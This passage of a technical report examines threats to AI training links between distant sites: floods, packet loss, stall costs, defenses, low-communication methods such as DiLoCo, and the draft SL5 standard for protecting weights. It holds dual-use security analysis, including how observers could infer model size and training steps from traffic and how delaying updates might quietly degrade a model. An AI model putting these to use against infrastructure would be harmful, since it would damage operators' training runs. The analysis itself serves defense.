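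Dobbins works for Netscout, which sells defenses, as does the engineer's employer. Neither person names a business tunnel that slowed down, and the affected networks mainly serve homes. But a shared router can delay its customers' traffic without failing. Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, simulated a link on which large transfers arrive at random. The slowest one percent of transfers waited about seven times the length of a transfer when the link was 70 percent full, and more than 20 times that length when it was 90 percent full. An attack that adds a fifth to a busy router's load can therefore delay traffic for everyone behind it.

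### Why small losses matter

Most internet software sends data with TCP, which slows down when packets disappear. The standard formula for the resulting speed of one connection is:

throughput = 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √p)

Here p is the fraction of packets lost. Hopps's rule for congested padding tunnels is the same formula in packets per second. The constant 1.22 assumes evenly spaced losses and an acknowledgment for every packet. Prasanna notes that it falls to 0.87 if the receiver acknowledges every second packet and rises to 1.31 if losses are random.

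With 9,000-byte packets, an 11-millisecond round trip and one packet lost in every 100,000, the formula gives a speed of 2.5 Gbit/s on a line that could carry 400 Gbit/s. A hundredfold increase in the loss rate cuts the speed by a factor of ten. Losses slow transfers more over longer distances, because the sender needs a round trip to detect each loss and many more to regain its speed.

The formula describes a long transfer limited only by packet loss, so it is wrong for short transfers and for those limited by the sender's or receiver's buffer. It overestimates throughput when losses are so heavy that the sender has to wait for timeouts. Newer versions of TCP also behave differently. CUBIC, the default in Linux, regains speed faster on long, fast paths, and BBR largely ignores scattered losses. The limit applies to each connection separately, so software can raise the total throughput by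 opening many connections at once, but the exchange then ends only when the slowest one finishes. If each of 64 connections has a one percent chance of a long delay, 47 percent of exchanges will include at least one such delay.

### RDMA and late packets

AI clusters mostly use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead of TCP. With RDMA, a network card writes data straight into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Engineers developed the common Ethernet version for use inside data centers, where they could prevent nearly all packet loss. Many of the cards that run it recover from a lost packet by a method called go-back-N, in which the sender retransmits that packet and everything it sent afterward.

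On a long link with a 400 Gbit/s rate and an 11-millisecond round trip, "everything afterward" can mean about 61,000 packets, the number in transit or awaiting acknowledgment at any moment. Prasanna estimates the useful share of the traffic as 1 ÷ (1 + pW), where W is that number of packets. The table compares this estimate with the TCP formula.

| Packets lost | Speed of one TCP connection | TCP connections needed to fill 400 Gbit/s | Useful share with go-back-N |
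|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 Gbit/s | 5 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 8 Gbit/s | 50 | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 Gbit/s | 160 | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 Gbit/s | 500 | 14% |

If one packet in 100,000 were lost, the 200-gigabyte exchange would take 6.4 seconds instead of four, and each fourteen-second step would be 17 percent longer. These figures come from a model that nobody has yet checked against a real link, and they assume that one connection fills the line. With 64 connections, each would have far fewer packets in flight, and the useful share would return to 99 percent. Prasanna's employer also sells long-distance capacity, so it benefits if customers want cleaner lines.

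Newer network cards use selective repeat, which resends only the missing packets, but the receiver still has to wait for them. In the modeling in *SDR-RDMA* (Khalilov, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a 128-megabyte message crossing 3,750 kilometers at 400 Gbit/s took three to ten times as long once more than one packet in 10,000 was lost. Messages above about 32 gigabytes were barely slowed, because the card could resend missing packets while it was still sending the rest. Training software usually cuts a gradient into many smaller messages, so it can't count on this overlap. Alternatively, the sender can use erasure coding, which adds spare data from which the receiver can rebuild lost packets. This uses up capacity, and ordinary network cards don't yet support it.

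Khalilov and colleagues also measured a real connection, 350 kilometers of a Swiss internet provider's fiber between Lugano and Lausanne, by sending test traffic at intervals over three days. With packets of eight kilobytes, losses ranged from one in 1,000 to more than one in ten. The researchers blame congestion in the provider's switches, but their test traffic doesn't slow down when packets are lost, so it may have contributed. On Microsoft's private optical networks, losses can be as low as one in 100 million. Using a shared link instead of a private one can therefore add more loss than a modest attacker would.

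Late packets also cause trouble, because network cards that use go-back-N treat a packet that arrives out of order as a loss. The encryptor's replay window further limits how late a packet can be. Kent's IPsec standard recommends a default window of 64 packets. At 400 Gbit/s, 64 large packets pass in about 12 microseconds, and the encryptor treats a packet delayed any longer than that as a replay. A window of 5,500 packets would tolerate a delay of a millisecond. An attacker can't use forged packets to push the window forward and make genuine ones look old, because the encryptor verifies the check value before it moves the window.

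### Slow networks in real training runs

*LLMPrism* (Jiang and colleagues), the Huawei Cloud study of network records, states that network congestion causes more than 81 percent of slowdowns in large training jobs. The figure comes from *Falcon* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of a shared cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs. *Falcon* examined 27 jobs from July 2024, each on 512 to 1,024 GPUs. Sixteen of them slowed down, and congestion alone explained 13 of those slowdowns (81.25 percent).

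The other three jobs had both congestion and failing GPUs, so congestion played some part in all 16. With so few cases, the true share of jobs with congestion alone could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 96 percent, even for that one cluster.

*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that slowdowns lasted 72 minutes on average and made the 27 jobs take 34.59 percent longer. In one job on 1,024 GPUs, congestion cut the training speed by 80 percent after about an hour. An overheating GPU then reduced it to a tenth of normal. Congestion also slowed 42 of the 107 small test jobs that the researchers ran on four machines each.

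When researchers investigated one of these cases, they found other jobs using the same link. This matters for a line between two sites, which may have no other users. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined 3,079 jobs on a dedicated cluster at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and found no slowdowns from competition for resources. Slowdowns from other causes were common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that slow workers affected 42.5 percent of the jobs and wasted 10.4 percent of the GPU hours, mostly because work was unevenly divided. The 81 percent figure comes from shared networks, so it is not a good estimate for a private wavelength.

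There is less evidence from long distances. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) describes training GPT-2, a small language model, on four machines under varying delay and bandwidth. Training slowed severely under conditions typical of wide-area networks. Camilli (2026), in *Distributed AI fabrics*, emulated a network on a single server and found that the communication burden grew in proportion to the number of machines. *MatchRDMA* (2026) reports a simulation of two data centers joined by 16 links of 100 Gbit/s. As the distance grew from one to 1,000 kilometers, ordinary RDMA slowed down because senders waited longer for acknowledgments. A redesigned scheme was up to 20 times as fast.

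Extra delay can therefore reduce speed without any packet loss. A network card that allows 550 megabytes of unacknowledged data can send just enough to fill a 400 Gbit/s line with an 11-millisecond round trip. If a detour doubles the round trip, the speed halves, the four-second exchange takes eight seconds, and each step takes 29 percent longer. The detour would barely slow a card with a larger allowance.

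### What a stall costs

The cost of an interruption is:

cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × hours lost

The hours lost include the outage, the restart time and any work the chips have to repeat. Suppose the run uses 36,000 chips, as in the one-trillion-parameter example, and each chip costs $2.50 an hour, the rate Prasanna uses as a placeholder. A full stall then costs $90,000 an hour. A company that owns its chips doesn't pay by the hour, but it loses the same computing time.

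Suppose also that restarting takes 30 minutes and that the sites save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so that after a crash they have to repeat 15 minutes of work on average.

| Event | Time lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35-second flood, and the job waits it out | 35 seconds | $875 |
| 35-second flood, and the job crashes | 46 minutes | $68,000 |
| One-hour stall, and the job waits it out | 1 hour | $90,000 |
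| One-hour stall, and the job crashes | 1 hour 45 minutes | $158,000 |
| Steps 3.6 percent longer throughout a 100-day run | 86 hours | $7.7 million |

The loss from a short flood depends far more on whether the job survives than on how long the flood lasts. Network cards drop a connection after a limited number of retries, sometimes within seconds, and longer limits would let the job survive a brief flood. Half an hour is also an optimistic restart time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that stopping, diagnosing and resuming a job takes several hours to days in total. With a three-hour restart, the 35-second flood would cost $293,000. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that criminals rented out parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

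Checkpoints limit how much work must be repeated after a crash. If the sites saved one every four hours, a crash would waste an average of two hours of work, or $180,000, compared with $22,500 for the half-hourly schedule. Without checkpoints, a crash on day 50 would waste $108 million. Checkpoints can't recover the time that chips spend idle while the link is down, and they help only if the run lasts long enough between interruptions to save a new one. If the link fails but both sites keep power, the software can also save the model immediately, so no work has to be repeated.

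The last row of the table uses a real slowdown described in *Guard* (2026), in which a job's steps took 8.7 seconds until engineers repaired a degraded network path and 8.4 seconds afterward. Such faults often pass ordinary health checks and can persist for a long time. On these assumptions, an attacker would waste more money with a slight slowdown that nobody noticed than with a spectacular outage.

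Restarting isn't always the right response to a slowdown. Wu and colleagues cite a measurement in which saving a 100-billion-parameter model took nearly 100 minutes, longer than the average slowdown they observed. Their system first waits, then moves work away from the slow parts, and restarts only when the accumulated delay reaches the time a restart would take.

### Keeping floods away

The simplest defense is to give the encryptors private addresses on a link that the internet can't reach. If the operator needs an internet tunnel as a backup, it can ask the carrier to discard everything sent to one encryptor except packets from the other. This rule suits a tunnel between two sites because each end has only one source of legitimate traffic. According to Dobbins, Aisuru's devices can't forge their source addresses, so the rule would stop their floods. It would also stop floods that attackers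 bounce off other people's servers, since these arrive from the servers' addresses. An attacker who could forge the other encryptor's address would still get through.

The carrier has to apply the rule upstream of any line the traffic could fill. The rule also has to be permanent, because a 35-second flood ends before anyone can respond to the alarm. Dobbins recommends separate internet connections for staff and for public services. By the same logic, neither should share a line with training traffic.

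Building enough capacity to absorb a flood is unrealistic for one tunnel. A site would need 79 ports of 400 Gbit/s to take in 31.4 Tbit/s, and one specialist told KrebsOnSecurity that the necessary network capacity now costs at least a million dollars a month. Spare capacity is more useful against partial degradation. A site that needs eight ports and has ten can take a lossy one out of service without slowing the run. With a physically separate second route, it can also stop using an entire path.

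### Encryptors that fail closed

An encryptor that loses its keys or breaks down can either stop all traffic (failing closed) or let it through unencrypted (failing open). AWS customers can choose either behavior on private connections that use MACsec.

Failing open keeps the training run going, but someone who can block the messages that set up the keys might make the link abandon encryption and then read the model's weights. The same interference causes only an outage if the encryptors fail closed. Failing closed is clearly right for a company whose weights are worth far more than $90,000.

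If encryptors stop traffic when their keys expire, key problems can cause outages. An operator can reduce the risk by running two encryptors side by side and by replacing keys long before they expire. If keys last 24 hours and the encryptors replace them after 12, engineers have half a day to repair a broken key exchange before traffic stops. The circuit breaker that Hopps recommends for constant-rate tunnels can also cause an outage. On a dedicated link, raising an alarm and switching to the other route would usually be better than shutting down.

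### Telling degradation from a fault

A dropped packet does not show who dropped it, and faults are common. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if each network link failed only once in five years on average. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a Meta training effort that averaged 1.25 incidents a day. A deliberate slowdown every few days would be easy to mistake for another fault.

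The usual instruments are of limited help. In synchronous training all the GPUs slow down together, so their readings don't show which part is causing the slowdown. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) warns that congestion can build up even when a link's average use looks low. Wu and colleagues' detector agreed with human inspectors on 498 of 499 test jobs, but it treats changes under ten percent as ordinary variation. It would therefore ignore a nine percent slowdown, which over a 100-day run would cost about $19 million on the assumptions above. LLMPrism instead flags durations more than three standard deviations above the average, which allows a tighter limit on a steady run.

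The encryptors can measure losses much more precisely. The sender counts the packets it sends, and the receiver counts those that arrive and pass the check. With a 200-gigabyte gradient, a loss of one packet in a million would mean roughly 22 missing packets in a single step. The comparison doesn't depend on the carrier's counters, which an intruder could alter. It should cover the training packets, because someone on the path who can tell the tunnels apart could slow the gradients and leave a separate test tunnel alone. Putting all traffic in one tunnel, or padding it to a constant rate, makes such targeting much harder.

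Other readings narrow down the cause:

- A weakening optical signal or a damaged fiber normally produces a rising number of corrected bit errors before packets start to disappear. If packets vanish while the signal stays clean, the cause is probably in a device that handles packets.
- Congestion tends to follow the carrier's busy hours and to affect its other customers. Losses that follow the training steps fit deliberate interference, but they also fit a line that overflows whenever a burst begins.
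- A longer round trip points to a detour.

Competing traffic can't cause packet loss on a dedicated wavelength with no routers between the sites, so persistent loss warrants investigation much sooner than it would on a shared network. Even on a dedicated wavelength, a failing card in the customer's own switch is a more likely cause than sabotage.

An operator can respond to losses before knowing whether someone caused them deliberately. It can move the traffic to a separate route and send test traffic over the old one. If only the test traffic suffers losses, the problem lies somewhere on the old route. Finding out whether anyone caused it requires the configuration and logs of the equipment there, which usually belong to the carrier. Engineers who restart a faulty router to restore service may erase some of this evidence.

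## Training methods that send less data between sites

A synchronous training run needs the link between sites at every step, so even a short outage stops both sites, and an observer can see each step in the traffic. Low-communication training makes the sites less dependent on the link. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning.

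### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the original method before presenting a newer version. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps. It uses an ordinary optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.
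3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it had at the start of the round. The result, called an outer gradient, has one entry per parameter and sums up all H steps.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round. It uses a second optimizer with momentum, which means that each change partly continues the direction of earlier rounds. This produces a much better model than simply averaging the sites' parameters.
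6. All copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

For two sites, the average traffic in each direction is:

average traffic = P × b ÷ (H × t)

P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes sent per parameter and t is the length of a step. Synchronous training sends P × b bytes at every step, so DiLoCo divides the traffic by H. The table applies the formula to the earlier one-trillion-parameter example, where each step takes 25 seconds of computation, and leaves out the time DiLoCo spends sending.

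| Method | Sent each way per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average traffic each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 16 bits per value | 2 TB | 30 seconds | 533 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo every 24 steps, 16 bits | 2 TB | 10 minutes | 27 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo every 24 steps, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 10 minutes | 6.7 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo every 100 steps, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 42 minutes | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo every 500 steps, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 3 hours 28 minutes | 0.3 Gbit/s |

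The longer the sites train without exchanging updates, the harder it is to combine their changes well. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes this as the tradeoff for sending less data, but also cites research in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same amount of computation. No public test seems to show how large H, the number of training steps between exchanges, can be for a model with a trillion parameters.

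### Streaming and compression

Plain DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because the sites still exchange a value for every parameter at once. Sending half a terabyte over a 5 Gbit/s link takes 13 minutes, and the chips are idle during that time. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and synchronizes each one on its own schedule. The sites also keep computing while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps later. This delay has little effect on the model if it is short.

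Compressed variants send fewer bits per value. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues reduced outer gradients from 16 bits to 4 while training a two-billion-parameter model, its error on held-out text rose by only 0.09 percent. The error rose by 32 percent with 2 bits and by 83 percent with 1 bit.

In simulations by Reddy, a 70-million-parameter language model tolerated 1-bit updates. Those runs covered only early training, and the same code failed on a much smaller network trained to completion, which needed about 5 bits. Four bits, rather than 1, therefore looks like a reasonable working figure for a full training run.

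### Decoupled DiLoCo

In plain and streaming DiLoCo, every site must still take part in each exchange, so one slow or broken site delays the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes this requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and connects them to a central synchronizer.

At every step, each learner sends the synchronizer a short progress report. The synchronizer collects one fragment of the model from the learners that have reported, merges the copies and applies the outer optimizer. It then sends the updated fragment back to the learners, which overwrite their own copies. Learners don't wait for the synchronizer or for one another. The synchronizer needs fragments from only a minimum number of learners, usually one in the experiments, but it allows others a grace window of up to about one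 step.

The headline results mix simulations with real training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centers | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | Simulated |
| Useful training time under frequent hardware failures | 27%, or 58% if the run can continue with fewer chips | 88% | Simulated |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |
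| Speed of a 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions | More than 10 to 20 times slower | About the same as in one data center | Real run |

The bandwidth comparison assumes a five-billion-parameter model, one-second steps and chips that compute 95 percent of the time. Synchronizing each fragment only every 24 steps reduces the required bandwidth by a factor of 24, and using 4-bit values reduces it by another factor of four. The remaining factor of about 2.5 probably comes mostly from sending data while the chips compute. With 16-bit values, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbit/s.

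The failure simulation assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds. The 27 percent figure is for ordinary training that stops completely whenever a chip fails. Google's Gemini 2.5 run could already continue with fewer chips, so 58 percent is the fairer comparison. The 88 percent figure is for eight learners, and it fell to 70 percent with two, as in a pair of training sites.

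Eight learners in four US regions trained the 12-billion-parameter model over real long-distance links that provided 2 to 5 Gbit/s, according to Douillard. The paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved the extra bandwidth that ordinary training needs. The run shows that the new method works on a modest link, but not that it would be 20 times faster than synchronous training over a link built for synchronous training.

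The researchers simulated only random hardware failures. They didn't cut, flood or deliberately slow the links, and an attacker wouldn't choose targets at random.

### What an observer can still see

Plain DiLoCo still sends one value per parameter in each burst, so an observer can estimate the model's size with the same uncertainty about compression as before. The step time is harder to infer because the interval between bursts covers H steps, and the observer may not know H. The bursts are still easy to notice, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin found with a run that synchronized every 500 steps.

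Decoupled DiLoCo can make individual steps visible again. In its published setup, each learner sends and receives one of 24 model fragments at every step. An observer who can separate these transfers could count the steps and estimate the model's size by adding up the sizes of 24 fragments. The fragments overlap in transit, which may blur the pattern on a slow link. Other traffic between the sites could also hide a few gigabits per second much more easily than a terabit-sized burst.

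### The cost of a constant 5 Gbit/s

Constant-rate padding costs much less at these speeds. A constant 5 Gbit/s tunnel sends 54,000 gigabytes a day in each direction. At the price assumed earlier, one cent per gigabyte, that costs $540 a day, or $54,000 over a 100-day run. Both directions together cost $108,000, which is less than the cost of the computing time lost in a 75-minute stall of the one-trillion-parameter run. A constant 3,200 Gbit/s tunnel would cost $34.6 million in each direction over the same 100 days.

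If the one-trillion-parameter run sent 4-bit updates every 40 steps, it would use an average of 4 of the 5 Gbit/s, so the encryptors would add only a quarter of a byte of filler for each useful byte. Equipment is also less of an obstacle, since LabN's software ran constant-rate tunnels at 10 Gbit/s in 2022.

The public internet is still poorly suited to such a tunnel, because the padding standard doesn't allow a fixed rate there. Under the standard's congestion formula, a tunnel between sites 700 miles apart could sustain 5 Gbit/s only if the network lost no more than about one packet in 14 million. A leased 10 Gbit/s wavelength would avoid the problem.

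### Outages and missed updates

With plain DiLoCo, a link cut between exchanges doesn't affect training if a crew repairs it before the next exchange. With Decoupled DiLoCo, all sites keep training when one loses its link. When the link returns, the isolated site overwrites its own fragments with the ones it missed, so most of the work it did while isolated may be lost. If eight equal sites share the one-trillion-parameter run, isolating one for an hour wastes up to about $11,000 of computing, compared with $90,000 if all eight stop.

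Missed updates can also make the model worse. Reddy simulated four sites training a 22,000-parameter network and measured how missed rounds affected its final error. Missing 2 percent of rounds had no clear effect, and missing 10 percent raised the error by about 2 to 4 percent. When the sites missed 20 to 25 percent of rounds, the error rose by 7 percent if the outages were short and by 16 percent if they were long. A network this small is weak evidence about a frontier model. Still, 2 percent of a 100-day run is two days, while the usual 99.999 percent availability target allows 86 seconds of downtime.

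Operators would gain little by building less reliable links to exploit this tolerance. In Reddy's simulation of a 1,000-kilometer link, sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates that one wavelength could carry, but relaxing the availability target added only 6 percent.

Delay is a subtler danger for Decoupled DiLoCo. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model on learners of different speeds. When the synchronizer merged updates as soon as one learner had sent its update, every chip stayed busy, but the average score on image tasks was 25.7. It was 37.6 when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners. The grace window restored the score to 37.0. Someone who delayed several sites' updates beyond that window might damage the model while the machines appeared to work normally. Nobody has tested such an attack, but an operator could watch for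 it by recording how many sites contribute to each merge.

Encryption also keeps transmission errors from reaching the model, because encryptors reject altered packets. Compressed updates include scale values that apply to whole blocks of parameters, and in Reddy's simulation, errors in one in a million of their bits ruined a language model's training.

### More sites, ordinary links and a synchronizer

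Douillard notes that existing internet connections between data centers can supply 2 to 5 Gbit/s without new custom infrastructure. Moving from dark fiber to one of these connections would let more people see the packets' outer headers and interfere with the traffic. Even a 1 Gbit/s flood would fill a fifth of a 5 Gbit/s line. A company can avoid these risks by leasing a small private circuit, which would be far cheaper than the fiber a synchronous run needs.

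The method also makes it practical to use spare chips at many locations. Every learner holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief needs to break into only one site to steal it. Each extra site also adds encryptors, keys and staff to protect.

A site that has been offline for a long time needs a much faster link than its average traffic requires. It has to copy the model and the optimizer state from a healthy learner, which together hold about three values per parameter. For a one-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per value, that is 6 terabytes, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes at 5 Gbit/s. The published design limits recovery to one synchronization cycle. If a cycle is 40 steps of 25 seconds each, the copy would need 48 Gbit/s. An operator would have to extend the limit or keep extra capacity available. Without padding, an observer would also see from this large one-way transfer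 that a site had failed and was rejoining.

Training also depends on the synchronizer. If it fails or becomes unreachable, the learners can continue for a while, but nothing combines their work and their models drift apart. Anyone watching the traffic at a central synchronizer could also see which sites were taking part. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so it is practical to put it in the best-protected building and keep a spare elsewhere. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement among all sites with approximate mixing that keeps their differences small. In its experiments, this method tolerated communication failures better and produced models comparable to DiLoCo's.

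### The SL5 standard

A proposed security standard would rule out even these smaller exchanges over a network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes protections against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL5 means Security Level 5, a term from RAND's 2024 report. The protections are meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The document is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to have the option of this protection by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't imply that they or their employers endorse it.

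The draft allows a developer's protected network to span several facilities, but not to connect to any outside network. Each link between facilities must have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the data. This follows the NSA's Rule of Two. The encryptors' cryptographic modules must also pass a US government validation program at the third of its four levels.

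Stricter rules apply to machines that can read the model's weights, including those that train it. The developer must put these machines in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility. Two enclaves may not connect directly over a network, even through two encryptors. Hardware must also limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that an intruder can't extract the weights quickly enough to be useful. Anything too large for that limit must be moved on encrypted physical media, such as disk drives.

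DiLoCo sends far less data than synchronous training, but still far more than a bandwidth limit meant to slow theft of the weights would allow. A 4 Gbit/s link that carries updates for the one-trillion-parameter model could also carry its two terabytes of weights in 67 minutes. To make stealing the weights take a year, the developer would have to limit the link to about 0.5 Mbit/s, and a single half-terabyte update would then take three months.

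Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules might make training across distant sites infeasible. They leave open whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several validated encryptors in series, and invite evidence that could change the requirement. Their draft identifies no specific weakness in such links. Their caution makes sense for weights that a state would spend a billion dollars to steal, but it is not evidence that states can break well-built encryptors.

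Availability is less settled in the draft. With two encryptors in series, a fault in either one stops the link if each is set to fail closed. The draft also leaves open how to design backups.

### Carrying updates on disks

Sites could ship updates to each other on physical drives. A 30-terabyte drive that takes 12 hours to arrive delivers an average of 5.6 Gbit/s, slightly more than the padded tunnel, and a half-terabyte update would fill a sixtieth of the drive. The problem is the delay. With 25-second steps, sites that exchange drives once a day would train alone for 3,456 steps, 144 times as long as in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments. If they kept training while the drives were in transit, each update would also be about 1,700 steps old on arrival.

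Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange data daily on physical media during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks. The method may suit this stage better than pre-training because the sites can spend much of their time generating attempts. No published experiment seems to have tested reinforcement learning with delays this long.

When data is shipped on drives, an eavesdropper on the fiber can't measure the traffic, and a remote attacker has no link to flood. But someone can follow, delay or rob the courier, and anyone who counted the trips would still learn that the sites were working together. A thief who took an encrypted drive would get only ciphertext, provided the key traveled separately. The receiving site would also have to check each drive for tampering before connecting it to machines that hold the weights.

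### How widely developers use these methods

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly reported using DiLoCo for the main training run of a flagship model. Google DeepMind is the most likely to have done so, but Douillard wrote in April only that the company was "exploring" such approaches. The models in its published tests had at most 12 billion parameters. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 72-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained over the internet with participants who didn't have to trust one another, but that is still much smaller than the one-trillion-parameter example.

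In the public examples from industry, companies have mostly moved toward bigger links. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google used ordinary data parallelism to divide the Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar strategy on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. In October 2026 WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart that are joined by 12 strands of dark fiber and work as a single cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing networks that join such clusters across regions.

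Chips cost far more than bandwidth, so a developer that can afford more fiber has a financial reason to buy it rather than use a method that needs less but makes the model slightly worse. Developers may be more willing to adopt these methods for fault tolerance. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper says the design's main purpose is to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working when some fail, and describes lower bandwidth as a secondary benefit.

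Some developers may already use low-communication training without reporting it. They could also combine it with synchronous training, because a Decoupled DiLoCo learner can itself be a large synchronous cluster. A company might train synchronously across neighboring buildings and exchange compressed updates between distant regions. The short links between buildings would then carry the heavy, regular traffic and need near-perfect uptime. The long links between regions would need little extra bandwidth for padding and could fail for a while without stopping the run.
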